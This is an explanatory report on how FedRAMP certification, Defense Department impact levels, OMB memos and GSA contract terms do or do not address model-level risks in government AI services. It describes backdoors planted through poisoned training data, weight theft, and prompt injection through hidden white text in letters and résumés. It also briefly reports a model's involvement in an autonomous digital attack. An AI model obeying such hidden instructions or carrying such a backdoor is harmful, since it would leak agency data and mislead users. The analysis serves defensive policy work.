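# FedRAMP, Defense Department Impact Levels and the Security of the AI Model Itself

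## How the US government approves cloud services that run AI models

The US government assesses commercial cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. A cloud service is software or computing power that a company operates in a data center and that customers reach over a network, so federal employees who use ChatGPT or Gemini at work are using one. FedRAMP is run by the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. Before the program began in 2011, each agency examined each service for itself; now many agencies can reuse one assessment. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has its own system, which builds on FedRAMP and grades services by "impact level", according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold.

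FedRAMP and the Defense Department's Impact Levels developed around an earlier concern, that intruders would get into the cloud and read, alter or block the government's data. An AI service also contains a model, which someone could alter, steal or manipulate with carefully worded input. Some of this can happen while the cloud around the model works as intended. People disagree about how much a FedRAMP certification or a Defense Department authorization reveals about these risks, and about who should check for them. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what a model consists of, how it reaches a government user, and what each party in the approval chain vouches for.

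### From the training cluster to the government user

A language model consists of a program, usually quite short, and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the program multiplies and adds. At the start of training the weights are random and the model produces gibberish. The developer runs text through the model on a cluster of specialized chips, has it guess each next word (more exactly, each next fragment of a word), measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions the weights encode nearly everything the model can do. Later training, in which the developer rewards helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests, changes the same weights, so the model's good conduct is not stored separately from its abilities.

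A model's weights are a file that can be copied, which matters for security. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips to run it can use the model without the developer's permission, inspect its workings, and train it further, for example to stop it from refusing requests. An ordinary user can do none of this. A civil servant using ChatGPT, for example, only sends text to a machine that holds the weights and gets text back.

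The weights get from the training cluster to that machine in one of two ways. In the first, the developer runs the service itself. For example, OpenAI is the cloud provider for agencies that use ChatGPT Enterprise or its API Platform, which lets their own software send requests to the models. People often call this the developer's own cloud, which is slightly misleading because the developer need not own the machines. Under the newer of its two types of certification, FedRAMP accepts only services that run on infrastructure it has already certified, and rejects companies that run their own.

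On the second route, a larger cloud company obtains a copy of the weights and serves the model from its own government data centers. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models under the name Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft seeks approval and answers the assessor's questions, although it did not train the model. Its customers can also run open-source models from a catalog on the same clouds (Phillips, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*). The weights of those models come from whoever published them.

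Both routes begin in the developer's training cluster and internal storage, which no agency sees. FedRAMP sets the scope of an assessment by following federal customer data, the information that agencies and their users supply to a service, so whether an assessment covers a given risk depends heavily on where along the route the risk arises.

### Three ways to compromise a model

Model-level compromise is a convenient name for tampering with a model, stealing its weights, or manipulating it through crafted inputs. These dangers differ from a breach of the cloud that hosts the model.

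Tampering means changing a model's weights or training data so that the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Suppose someone slips a few hundred code samples into the training data, each with a particular comment line before an insecure password check. The finished model may write sound code in ordinary use and in the developer's tests, but write the insecure version whenever that comment appears. Engineers call this hidden behavior a backdoor and the comment its trigger. A cloud provider could store and serve the model flawlessly, encrypt every connection and log every access, and still deliver the backdoor to its customers.

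An engineer at the developer, or an intruder with that engineer's password, could steal the model by copying its weights from a research cluster to a machine outside the company. No agency's data would be exposed, and the government's service would keep running. But the thief would have a working copy of the model the government relies on, and could study its internals without time pressure to find inputs that defeat it. If the thief worked for a rival state, that state would also gain the model's abilities without paying to train it.

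Manipulation changes a model's behavior through its inputs, without altering its weights. For example, an analyst at an agency might ask an AI assistant to summarize a letter from a member of the public. The letter could contain an instruction, written in white text on a white background so the analyst cannot see it, to search the analyst's mailbox and copy the results into a web link. The model receives the visible and hidden text as one stream and may follow the hidden instruction. The attacker only has to write the letter and does not need to break into any system. A model's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps to its intended behavior when given such inputs.

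These dangers can make one another worse. For instance, stolen weights help an attacker craft inputs. But the dangers still require different checks. Examining the hosting cloud's login records might reveal a theft from that cloud, but probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model file when it arrived.

### The chain of approval

A company that wants to sell a cloud service to agencies starts by deciding which kind of certification to seek. FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026, launched on June 24, 2026, require the company to have a listing in the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public catalog, and then to submit a certification package (FedRAMP, 2026). The package describes the service, explains how the company implements and tests each applicable rule, and includes a sample of the report that the company will keep supplying afterwards. The company must have checked within the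 seven days before submission that the package reflects the current state of the service. It must also apply in its own name and remains accountable for the accuracy of the whole package, including anything outside firms wrote.

The next party is the independent assessor, a firm that FedRAMP recognizes and the provider hires. Older documents call it a third-party assessment organization, or 3PAO. FedRAMP (2026) explains that it stopped using the term partly because the same firms assess some customers and advise others, and called themselves 3PAOs in both roles. For all but the entry-level class, the assessor must have completed its work no more than three months before the application. If the assessment is three to nine months old, the assessor may review only what has changed since. FedRAMP lists among its own duties "relying on such independent assessors" to validate the material and attest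 to its quality.

FedRAMP then grants or refuses certification. Certification means that the service has been through a standard assessment and that agencies have adequate information to make their own decisions. FedRAMP does not accept risk on behalf of any agency or decide whether a provider is "secure enough" for government use. Until May 4, 2026, it called the result an "authorization", and many people still do, though the word suggests more than the program delivers. FedRAMP has no contract with the provider. If a provider breaks the rules, FedRAMP can only ask for corrective action and, failing that, revoke the certification.

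An agency official decides whether to accept the risk of running a particular information system and, if so, signs an authorization to operate. The certified cloud service is usually one component of that system. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of its rules for agencies, requires them to work from the existing certification package. FedRAMP's guidance on certification classes advises an agency to determine first how sensitive its own system is. The agency should then read the package to see whether the service has sufficient protections, and record what it will configure and operate itself. After reading the same package, one agency might reasonably accept a chatbot for drafting press releases that another would refuse for handling tax records.

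On the traditional path, an agency sponsors the service, reviews it and signs its own authorization to operate before FedRAMP checks the package for completeness and certifies the service for other agencies. The Consolidated Rules added a second path, program certification, in which the provider applies directly to FedRAMP without a sponsor. FedRAMP prefers this path for services that qualify, and it means an AI company with no federal customers yet doesn't have to find an agency sponsor first.

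### Certification classes, Rev5 and 20x

FedRAMP used to sort services into Low, Moderate and High, but now has four classes, A to D. The two right-hand columns below apply to 20x, the newer type of certification. Under 20x, a provider must demonstrate a set of Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of security outcomes.

| Class | Nearest old level | Intended use | Automated checks for each indicator | Record of past measurements |
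|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (entry level) | Services new to the federal market | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | Small-scale or light use | At least 1, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | Common services across a whole agency | At least 2, mandatory | 6 months |
| D | High | Mission-critical work, where failure could cripple an agency or cost lives | At least 4, mandatory | 18 months |

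A new service without such a record can still be certified if it has the measurement systems in place and agrees to keep one. For Class A, a provider can also rely on an assessment it passed in the past year for another purpose, such as SOC 2 Type II, a common private-sector audit of a company's security controls. It need not hire a FedRAMP-recognized assessor before applying, and it has to address only seven of the Key Security Indicators. FedRAMP expects the provider to move up to another class once a first agency has adopted the service.

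FedRAMP says its classes "are unrelated to the overall security of a cloud service offering", so Class D should not be read as the safest. The classes differ in how much information the provider must share and how much reporting and maintenance it commits to. Agencies also should not treat them as exact replacements for the old levels. The warning about security is fair but perhaps a little overstated, since a provider that must run four automated checks on each indicator will probably notice more of its own failures than one that runs none. Even a Class D certificate, however, only commits the provider to supplying evidence, and what that evidence covers is a separate question.

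How a provider shows that its service is secure depends in part on the type of FedRAMP certification. The older type, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls (safeguards) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under Rev5, the provider documents how it meets each control on a long list. Because the government wrote the catalog for systems that agencies build themselves, companies have often built a separate government edition of their product. Under 20x, which the General Services Administration announced in March 2025, the provider chooses its own security methods, and software in the running service continuously measures whether they work. FedRAMP designed 20x for services that run on certified cloud infrastructure and change often, as most commercial AI products do.

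According to *Time for a Change* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, FedRAMP will take no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027 and plans to end existing Rev5 certifications by December 31, 2028. Under the preview of the rules, existing certifications would have continued until "at least" that date. The phase-out is difficult for Class D, the most demanding class, because providers can currently reach it only through Rev5 with an agency sponsor. In *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, published in September 2026, FedRAMP proposed extending the newer type of certification, 20x, to Class D. In October it published draft requirements for a pilot.

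### Defense Department impact levels

The Defense Department sets out its levels in the Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) maintains. There are four:

- Impact level 2 (IL2) is for information that the department has cleared for public release, and for other unclassified information of low sensitivity.
- IL4 is for controlled unclassified information. This is material that is not secret but that law or policy obliges the government to protect, such as the health records of military personnel.
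- IL5 is for controlled unclassified information that needs more protection than IL4 affords, and for unclassified national security systems, for example those that serve intelligence work or the command of forces.
- IL6 is for classified information up to the level of Secret.

Impact Levels 1 and 3 belonged to an earlier scheme, and the Defense Department merged them into Levels 2 and 4. The official responsible for a set of information decides which level it needs.

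DISA also grants the approval, called a provisional authorization. It requires FedRAMP's baseline as a minimum and adds defense requirements that increase with the level. For IL5, the starting point is FedRAMP High, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)*. Much as civilian agencies use FedRAMP certification, defense organizations can rely on the provisional authorization when they decide to use a service, instead of running a full approval process of their own.

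The guide contains no "Impact Level 7", though some press reports mention one. Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* describes IL6 as the department's highest level and lists top secret work separately, under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' rule for approving information systems. Phillips makes the same distinction. Reporters who write "IL7" most likely mean top secret networks, but DISA grants no provisional authorization at that level.

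### AI services with approval so far

The main approvals and agreements for AI services, with what has happened since, are these:

- February 2025: DISA authorized Azure OpenAI Service at IL6, and Microsoft announced it that April. The service had joined Microsoft's FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approvals in September 2024 and had gained approval for its top secret cloud earlier in 2025, so it now covered every level of classification.
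- April 2026: OpenAI (2026) announced a 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform. This came out of a pilot, and the service now counts as a pilot Class C certification.
- May 2026: The Defense Department made agreements with AI companies for the use of their models on classified networks. An agreement to supply a model is a separate matter from the authorization of the system that runs it.
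- August 2026: The Defense Department added ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, both at IL5, to GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI. The platform had opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. By the time of the Grok launch, MeriTalk reports, it had drawn more than 1.7 million users from a workforce of over 3 million.
- November 2026: FedRAMP announced its first Class C certification under the full 20x rules, for the AI search company Perplexity. The Marketplace listing has a status date of October 28, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

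AI companies had early access to 20x. The pilot for the Moderate level, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026, was open only to participants in the first pilot, AI services that FedRAMP had chosen to prioritize, and a few kinds of compliance tool. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). In early November 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported only seven Class A certifications, twelve pilot certifications at Class B (including Gemini for Government), and over a dozen pilots at Class C. But nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including one from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

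Perplexity presented its certification as a way of putting "accurate SI" in the hands of public servants. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. It defines SI as whatever the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence, so the term does not indicate how capable a system is. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that both terms appear side by side on the websites of the State and Energy Departments,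 so anyone searching recent federal documents for rules on AI has to look for both.

The list above names services, but the models inside them change much faster than the approvals do. When OpenAI announced its authorization in April 2026, the strongest model it offered agencies was GPT-5.5. It planned to add more features through significant change notifications, which providers use to report changes to a service that is already certified. By early August, agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models through the same ChatGPT Enterprise offering, which had kept its approval even though the model weights were new. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that one of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack only weeks earlier.

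## The view that cloud certification should cover the service and leave the model to agencies

One view of model-level compromise is that FedRAMP should continue to examine the cloud service and leave each agency to judge whether the model inside it suits the agency's purpose. In its guidance for agencies, FedRAMP calls this division the shared responsibility model. The agency is responsible for everything particular to its own use, including how it configures the service and which of its other systems it connects to it.

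An agency that adopts a certified chatbot can rely on the provider's evidence about encryption and logging, but it has to decide for itself which employees may log in and which mailboxes the chatbot may read.

### The case for judging a model by its use

The same model may be harmless for drafting letters but dangerous for choosing military targets, because a civil servant can correct a mistake in a letter in a minute, while a mistake in targeting could kill people. A single government-wide decision would have to be based on one use or the other. If FedRAMP approved a model based on its use for letters, a commander might assume it was also safe for targeting. If FedRAMP required the reliability that targeting needs, civil servants would wait a long time for a tool they could safely use for letters today.

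FedRAMP already applies this reasoning when it explains which uses need a certified service. An agency that runs an AI coding assistant on a private code repository needs a certified service because the assistant reads information the agency must protect. If the agency's developers use the same assistant on code that is already public, FedRAMP's requirements do not apply.

The coding example also shows a weakness in the argument. FedRAMP sorts these uses by the sensitivity of the information given to the assistant, but a backdoor does harm through the assistant's output. An assistant that writes an insecure password check whenever a certain comment appears in the code would be about as dangerous in a public repository as in a private one, if the agency runs the code.

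A further argument is that the rule for sharing FedRAMP assessments among agencies suits cloud infrastructure better than AI models. In *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the executive branch, requires agencies to presume that the security assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for their own authorizations at the same level or below. An agency can set the presumption aside only if it has a "demonstrable need" for more, or if it finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient". The presumption works well for encryption in a data center, which is the same for every customer, but it would work badly for a judgment that a model reads X-rays well enough, since most agencies will never use the model for that.

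Models also change faster than approvals do. A certificate for one set of ChatGPT Enterprise's weights would have needed replacing within about four months.

### FedRAMP's five criteria for AI services

FedRAMP has singled out AI services for special treatment, though for reasons that have little to do with the model. In a letter of August 12, 2025, the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology heads, urgently asked it to prioritize AI chatbots for federal workers. Six days later FedRAMP (2025) put five criteria into effect, and a service had to meet all of them:

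1. The service offers "enterprise-grade features". FedRAMP names single sign-on (one login for many services), SCIM provisioning (a standard way to create and delete user accounts automatically), access rules based on each user's role, and real-time analytics.
2. The provider guarantees to separate and protect customers' data. If it trains a model on an agency's data, what the model learns must stay in that agency's environment unless the agency agrees otherwise.
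3. At least five of the two dozen or so major agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act lists want the service, or the Chief Information Officers Council specifically recommends it.
4. Agencies can buy the service through the Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog of ready-made contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs.
5. The provider can meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance.

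None of these criteria concerns how a developer guards its training data against tampering, who can copy the weights, or how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a document. The data criterion comes closest, because a model trained on an agency's records can reveal some of their contents. It protects the agency's data from leaking through the model, but it does not protect the weights that the developer made before the agency became a customer.

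These criteria decided only which companies FedRAMP would prioritize. A company that met them still had to pass the 20x assessment, so the list alone cannot show that FedRAMP ignored the model. It does show which kinds of services the government wanted to authorize quickly. In its announcement, GSA stressed that 20x shortened the process "from months to a few weeks" and admitted that the push would delay other FedRAMP projects. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list.

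### What OMB requires of agencies that use AI

Under this view, the quality of an agency's own checks matters greatly. OMB set the main requirements for these checks in two April 2025 memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it. According to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, much of the memoranda's approach to risk carries over from the Biden administration.

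OMB's memorandum on AI use, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights or safety. Using AI to decide who receives a benefit would normally count, unlike using it to draft a press release.

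Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone at the agency who had no part in development must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. This signature is separate from the authorization to operate, which covers the information system rather than the use of AI. After deployment, the agency must keep monitoring the AI's performance and security, including any changes. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must stop it safely.

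These are serious duties, but they leave out a lot. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices. OMB lists deliberate manipulation of an AI as a source of risk but does not require agencies to try manipulating the model themselves. It mentions model weights mainly as something agencies should share with one another when they own them.

The memorandum also excludes AI in national security systems, which almost certainly include military targeting systems. OMB's main rules for judging a model by its use therefore do not cover the example that best supports doing so. OMB instead refers agencies to the Defense Department's own policies, such as its directive on autonomy in weapon systems.

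The same memorandum encourages agencies buying AI to record where a model's training data came from, keep testing the model after purchase, and check that the vendor has not trained it on the test questions. The training data records could help trace a backdoor, though agencies need only keep them "where practicable". The companion memorandum, M-25-22, directs agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts. GSA wrote a standard clause to carry out that guidance, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

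### GSA's contract clause for AI

GSA published the first draft of its clause in March 2026 as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. By June it had revised the clause and renamed it "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) reported in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft still set out duties for four kinds of company, including the model's developer. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that those duties would apply to developers who had no contract with the government.

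Industry objected. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," in a comment that Will (2026) quotes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA largely agreed, and in the final version it deleted its definition of a model developer and required the prime contractor to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

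This matters when a cloud company serves another company's model, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. If the developer provides a copy of the weights and never handles government data, it probably has no obligations under the clause. But the developer is the one that knows how it trained the model and who could have copied the weights.

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, so GSA can use it ahead of a formal rulemaking. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) says GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6. The clause applies to products in which a language model is a material feature and receives or produces government data. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Will and Zava, 2026) describes the terms below, which come closest to giving an agency some control over the model itself.

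| Subject | What the agency gets | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The right to run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it | The contractor owes only "best efforts" to provide the tools |
| Weaker safeguards | Notice within seven days of a material change that weakens guardrails or makes answers less truthful | The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change |
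| Replacement of a model | Access to the old and new models together, for 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one | "Reasonable efforts" only, and weaker duties if another company controls the old model's retirement |
| Suspension | The right to stop using the model at any time | Useful only once the agency knows of a problem |
| End of contract | Deletion of government data and custom work, including weights fine-tuned for the agency | The developer's original weights are a separate matter |

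The testing right is probably the most valuable of these for model security. A model can behave differently once an agency has connected it to documents and tools, so testing the finished system reveals behavior that a vendor's demonstration would miss. The right to try a replacement model is also useful, because a new model has new weights and the agency's earlier test results may no longer apply.

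### Can an agency measure the risk it accepts?

The main objection is that this view leaves agencies with a risk they cannot measure. An agency cannot normally inspect a commercial model's weights or visit the laboratory that trained it. OMB effectively concedes this by telling agencies that lack access to a model, its code or its data to test it by sending queries and observing the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. In the second case, the agency must also trust the vendor to run the test honestly. GSA's June draft added another obstacle by exempting trade secrets from the documentation that contractors must supply, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

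Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that agencies can still test a model's outputs, limit what they use it for, and demand contract terms. How much these measures help depends on the danger.

Leaving the model to agencies works best against manipulation. An agency can hide instructions in sample letters and see whether its assistant follows them. A central tester could not do this as well, because the harm depends on which mailboxes and tools the agency has connected. The agency can also stop the assistant from opening web links, so a hidden instruction to send data out that way fails even if the model tries to follow it. Passing the agency's tests is useful, though it shows resistance only to the attacks that someone thought to try.

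Output tests are much less effective against tampering. If a backdoor's trigger occurred in one of every thousand test inputs, 3,000 tests would have about a 95% chance of including it at least once, since the chance of missing it every time is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The tester would still have to notice that the answer was wrong. But an attacker chooses the trigger and has no reason to choose a common one. If it is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possibilities. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take about three billion years.

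Limiting a model's uses helps even when nobody finds the backdoor. If a model only drafts letters, a person who reads each one before it goes out can catch a strange one. Limiting uses is harder with the services FedRAMP chose to expedite, which it described as being for "routine and repeated use by federal workers". A general-purpose chatbot has no single use that an official can assess in advance. One employee will ask it to shorten an email, and another will ask it to write a script that runs on the agency's servers.

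If someone steals a model's weights from its developer, the theft leaves no trace in the model's answers, so an agency would have to learn of it from someone else. GSA's clause requires the contractor to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. But a thief could copy weights from a research cluster without touching any government data, and such a theft probably would not count as a violation.

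The argument from use is therefore a strong case for having agencies accept the risk, but a much weaker one for having them collect the evidence. Which agency uses a model does not affect whether its weights contain a backdoor or have been stolen. FedRAMP exists to establish such facts once for everyone, and OMB's 2024 memorandum already allows FedRAMP assessments to include attacks by expert "red teams". If every agency has to investigate the same weights separately, the government will repeat the kind of duplication it created FedRAMP to end for cloud services. A defender can still answer that a shared model check would go out of date with each new version, or that no test is yet good enough to be worth sharing. These practical objections are better than the claim that the model is the agency's business alone.

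## The view that existing security controls already reach the model

If facts about a model's weights are worth establishing once for all agencies, the easiest way to do it would be through the safeguards that assessors already check. A model's weights are a file, and the model is one component of a computer system. SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, has no special control for spreadsheets, but a spreadsheet of tax records must still be protected. On this view, the existing controls already cover the model, and agencies and assessors only need an explanation of how to apply them.

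NIST takes roughly this position in *COSAiS Use Cases*, part of a project to write those explanations. The paper describes the SP 800-53 controls as a foundation for managing risk to AI "using methods similar to those required for any type of software". This approach is attractive because cloud providers already keep inventories and change logs, and independent assessors already know how to check them. Adding a line to the inventory would be much quicker than setting up a new kind of inspection.

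### Five controls applied to a weight file

The catalog sorts controls into families with two-letter codes, such as CM for configuration management. FedRAMP's Rev5 lists show which controls each certification class requires. Four controls and one whole family matter most for a model.

Component inventory (CM-8) requires a provider to keep an accurate, current list of everything in its system, in enough detail to track each item. For a model, the entry could give the version, the storage location, the person responsible and a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Someone investigating a strange answer could then find out which weights produced it. But the provider chooses the level of detail, so one company might list each weight file while another lists "language model service" as a single item, and both could pass. The inventory also covers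 only the assessed system, so it would not show copies of the weights on research machines elsewhere.

Under change control (CM-3), the provider decides which kinds of change need approval, reviews each proposed change for its effect on security, and records the decision. From Class C upward, it must also test a change before completing it. Someone at the provider would therefore presumably have to approve replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 after seeing test results, but would have little other evidence to judge by. A programmer can read twenty changed lines of code and notice that one skips the password check, but two versions of a model may differ in nearly all of a trillion numbers, and no reviewer will find a backdoor by reading the differences.

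Software, firmware and information integrity (SI-7) is the best fit of the five. The provider selects software, firmware and information to protect, uses tools that detect unauthorized changes to them, and decides in advance how to respond to any it finds. The developer could calculate a hash of the finished weights, and each server could recalculate it before loading the file. If an intruder has altered even one weight, the hashes won't match. The check is quick. At one gigabyte per second, a server would need about 17 minutes for a one-terabyte model, and splitting the file among several machines would shorten that.

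A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash, so the check would not detect a backdoor added during training. The provider also selects what to protect, so it could monitor its web servers, leave out the weights, and perhaps still satisfy the control. A related control, signed components (CM-14), requires a provider to verify a digital signature before installing a component. Microsoft could use such a signature to confirm that a weight file came from OpenAI. However, FedRAMP includes CM-14 only in Class D, and the control covers software and firmware, which arguably do not include weights.

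Developer testing and evaluation (SA-11) requires the provider to have the developer of a system or component plan and run security tests, produce evidence of the results, and fix the flaws. For a model, the evidence could include how often it follows instructions hidden in documents. From Class C upward, FedRAMP adds static code analysis, in which a tool looks for mistakes in a program without running it. Such a tool would find almost nothing to examine in a model's file of numbers. FedRAMP also adds threat modeling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. This applies quite well to models.

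But SA-11 sets no passing score and doesn't specify which attacks the developer should try. A cloud company that hosts someone else's model also needs the developer's cooperation. Microsoft can require testing in a contract with OpenAI, but the publisher of a free open-source model has no obligation to test it for Microsoft.

The supply chain family (SR) requires a provider to plan for risks from its suppliers, work with them to correct weaknesses, and guard against counterfeit parts. One control calls for agreements under which suppliers report compromises. A company that hosts another developer's model could use these controls to ask who was able to alter the training data, and to require the developer to tell it if anyone did. The controls help less when the developer runs the service itself, because the model then has no outside supplier.

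The largest omission from FedRAMP's Rev5 lists is provenance (SR-4), which appears in none of them. The control requires records of where a component and its associated data came from. For a model, those records would naturally include the training data, where an attacker may plant a backdoor.

The argument is mostly right about the text of these controls, because none of them except CM-14 excludes a weight file. But the controls leave so many choices to the provider that they also permit an assessment in which nobody looks at the weights. The table shows where FedRAMP includes each control under Rev5 and which Key Security Indicators FedRAMP relates to that control under 20x.

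| Control | Rev5 classes | Closest 20x indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Component inventory (CM-8) | B, C, D | Generating Inventories |
| Change control (CM-3) | C, D | Logging Changes; Validating Throughout Deployment |
| Integrity (SI-7) | C, D | Enforcing Intended State; Validating Resource Integrity |
| Developer testing (SA-11) | C, D | Mitigating Supply Chain Risk |
| Supply chain family (SR) | Part of the family in B, C and D; supplier reviews from C; tamper resistance only in D | Mitigating Supply Chain Risk; Monitoring Supply Chain Risk |

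### What the Key Security Indicators contain

The current list, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), contains 46 indicators in ten groups. None mentions AI, model weights or adversarial testing. Two use the word "model", but only in the phrase "authorization model", which means a scheme for deciding who may do what.

FedRAMP did not remove anything about AI models when it shortened its list of indicators. According to its *Changelog* (2026), the count fell from 60 to 46 mainly because ten indicators became ordinary certification rules and four on staff training were combined into one. FedRAMP also warns that a short list of indicators does not mean a short list of duties, since more than 150 other rules apply to providers.

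The broader of the two supply chain indicators is "Potential supply chain risks are persistently identified, reviewed, and mitigated." This covers a model from an outside developer, as it does almost everything else a company buys. The narrower one is "Third party software information resources are automatically monitored for upstream vulnerabilities". This works well for a code library with a known flaw, because someone has published a warning that a monitoring tool can pick up. There is no such warning for a backdoor that a model's developer doesn't know about.

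Two more indicators are relevant to tampering. Under Enforcing Intended State, a provider uses automated services that assess all machine-based information resources and "automatically enforce their intended operational state". For a model, such a service could replace an altered weight file with the approved copy. Validating Resource Integrity calls for cryptographic checks, the simplest of which is a hash. Federal law defines information resources broadly, as "information and related resources", so a weight file probably counts as one. FedRAMP also tied the indicators more closely to the older controls on October 13, 2026, when it added SI-7 to the controls that it relates to Enforcing Intended State.

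FedRAMP has an "Optional" version of five indicators:

- Enforcing Intended State
- Authorizing Log Access, on who may read the logs
- Preventing Residual Risk, on clearing up leftovers after a change
- Removing Unwanted Data, on deleting customer data when an agency asks
- Validating Communications, on checking that messages between machines are authentic

The two indicators on tampering applied only at the Moderate level in the pilot version, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025), so they are probably now optional for Class B and mandatory for Class C. Neither supply chain indicator has an optional version. But a Class A provider need not address any of these four. The closest of the seven Class A indicators is Securing Information, which covers protecting information from "unwanted access or modification". The provider could read that as including the weights.

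In one respect, 20x may reach further than Rev5. Rev5 omits SI-7 for Class B, whereas Validating Resource Integrity has no optional version and so appears to apply to Class B under 20x. However, FedRAMP says only that providers "SHOULD" apply every indicator to everything in the scope of the assessment, and it reserves "MUST" for stricter duties. 20x may also require less attack testing than Rev5, which requires penetration testing, in which experts try to break into the system, from Class B upward and red team exercises from Class C. FedRAMP does not relate either control to any of the 46 indicators, although one of its many other rules may cover them.

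Providers choose their own methods under 20x, so whether their checks cover the model's weights can depend on the provider. For Validating Resource Integrity, a careful AI company could offer a hash check of every weight file as one of the two automated checks that Class C requires, while a less careful one could check only its servers' operating systems. An agency would have to read both packages closely to see the difference.

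### NIST's unfinished overlays

A control overlay would narrow these choices. It selects controls for one kind of system and explains how to apply each of them there. NIST published a concept paper on overlays for AI in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the first one in January 2026. In October 2026 it changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS, to comply with the President's order on "Super Intelligence". The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, gives model weights as an example of the components that the overlays will address. NIST proposes five use cases:

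- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data
- using a single AI agent, which takes actions with limited human supervision
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

The developer overlay would come closest to the places where tampering with training data happens. NIST envisions mapping SP 800-53 to two of its other documents. SP 800-218A sets out secure ways to develop generative AI and identifies the security-critical parts of a model, and the draft AI 800-1 deals with the misuse of powerful models. NIST added that the work depends on resources.

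NIST's (2026) outline covers predictive AI and gives two examples, forecasting when equipment will need repair and screening job applicants' résumés. It refers to "model artifacts" but never to weights. Some of the draft guidance would also apply to a language model. NIST suggests limiting each automated account to particular datasets and model artifacts, so that a program that only answers users' questions cannot modify the model. It warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behavior, and wants providers to analyze that behavior whenever they assess a change. It also expects organizations to hold back a model until it meets their own quality metrics, which can include resistance to known attacks.

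The guidance on manipulation is less convincing. NIST recommends checking inputs for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into something like a web form. Those commands follow a strict grammar, so software can usually tell them apart from a customer's name and address, but an instruction to a language model can be an ordinary English sentence. If the résumé screener used a language model, an applicant could add a line in white text asking the model to rank them first, and a filter that looks for system commands would miss it.

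NIST also treats the five controls above unevenly. It drafted guidance on only one part of them, threat modeling under SA-11, and wants organizations to use the same methods whether they build a model or buy it. It lists change control, integrity, provenance and component authenticity as topics it may add later. The outline does not mention component inventory, perhaps because NIST assumes the organization already has the standard controls for a moderate-impact system. NIST also drafted guidance on preventing exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of data out of a system. It applied that guidance to deployment and maintenance but not to training, reasoning that ordinary IT methods may be enough during training.

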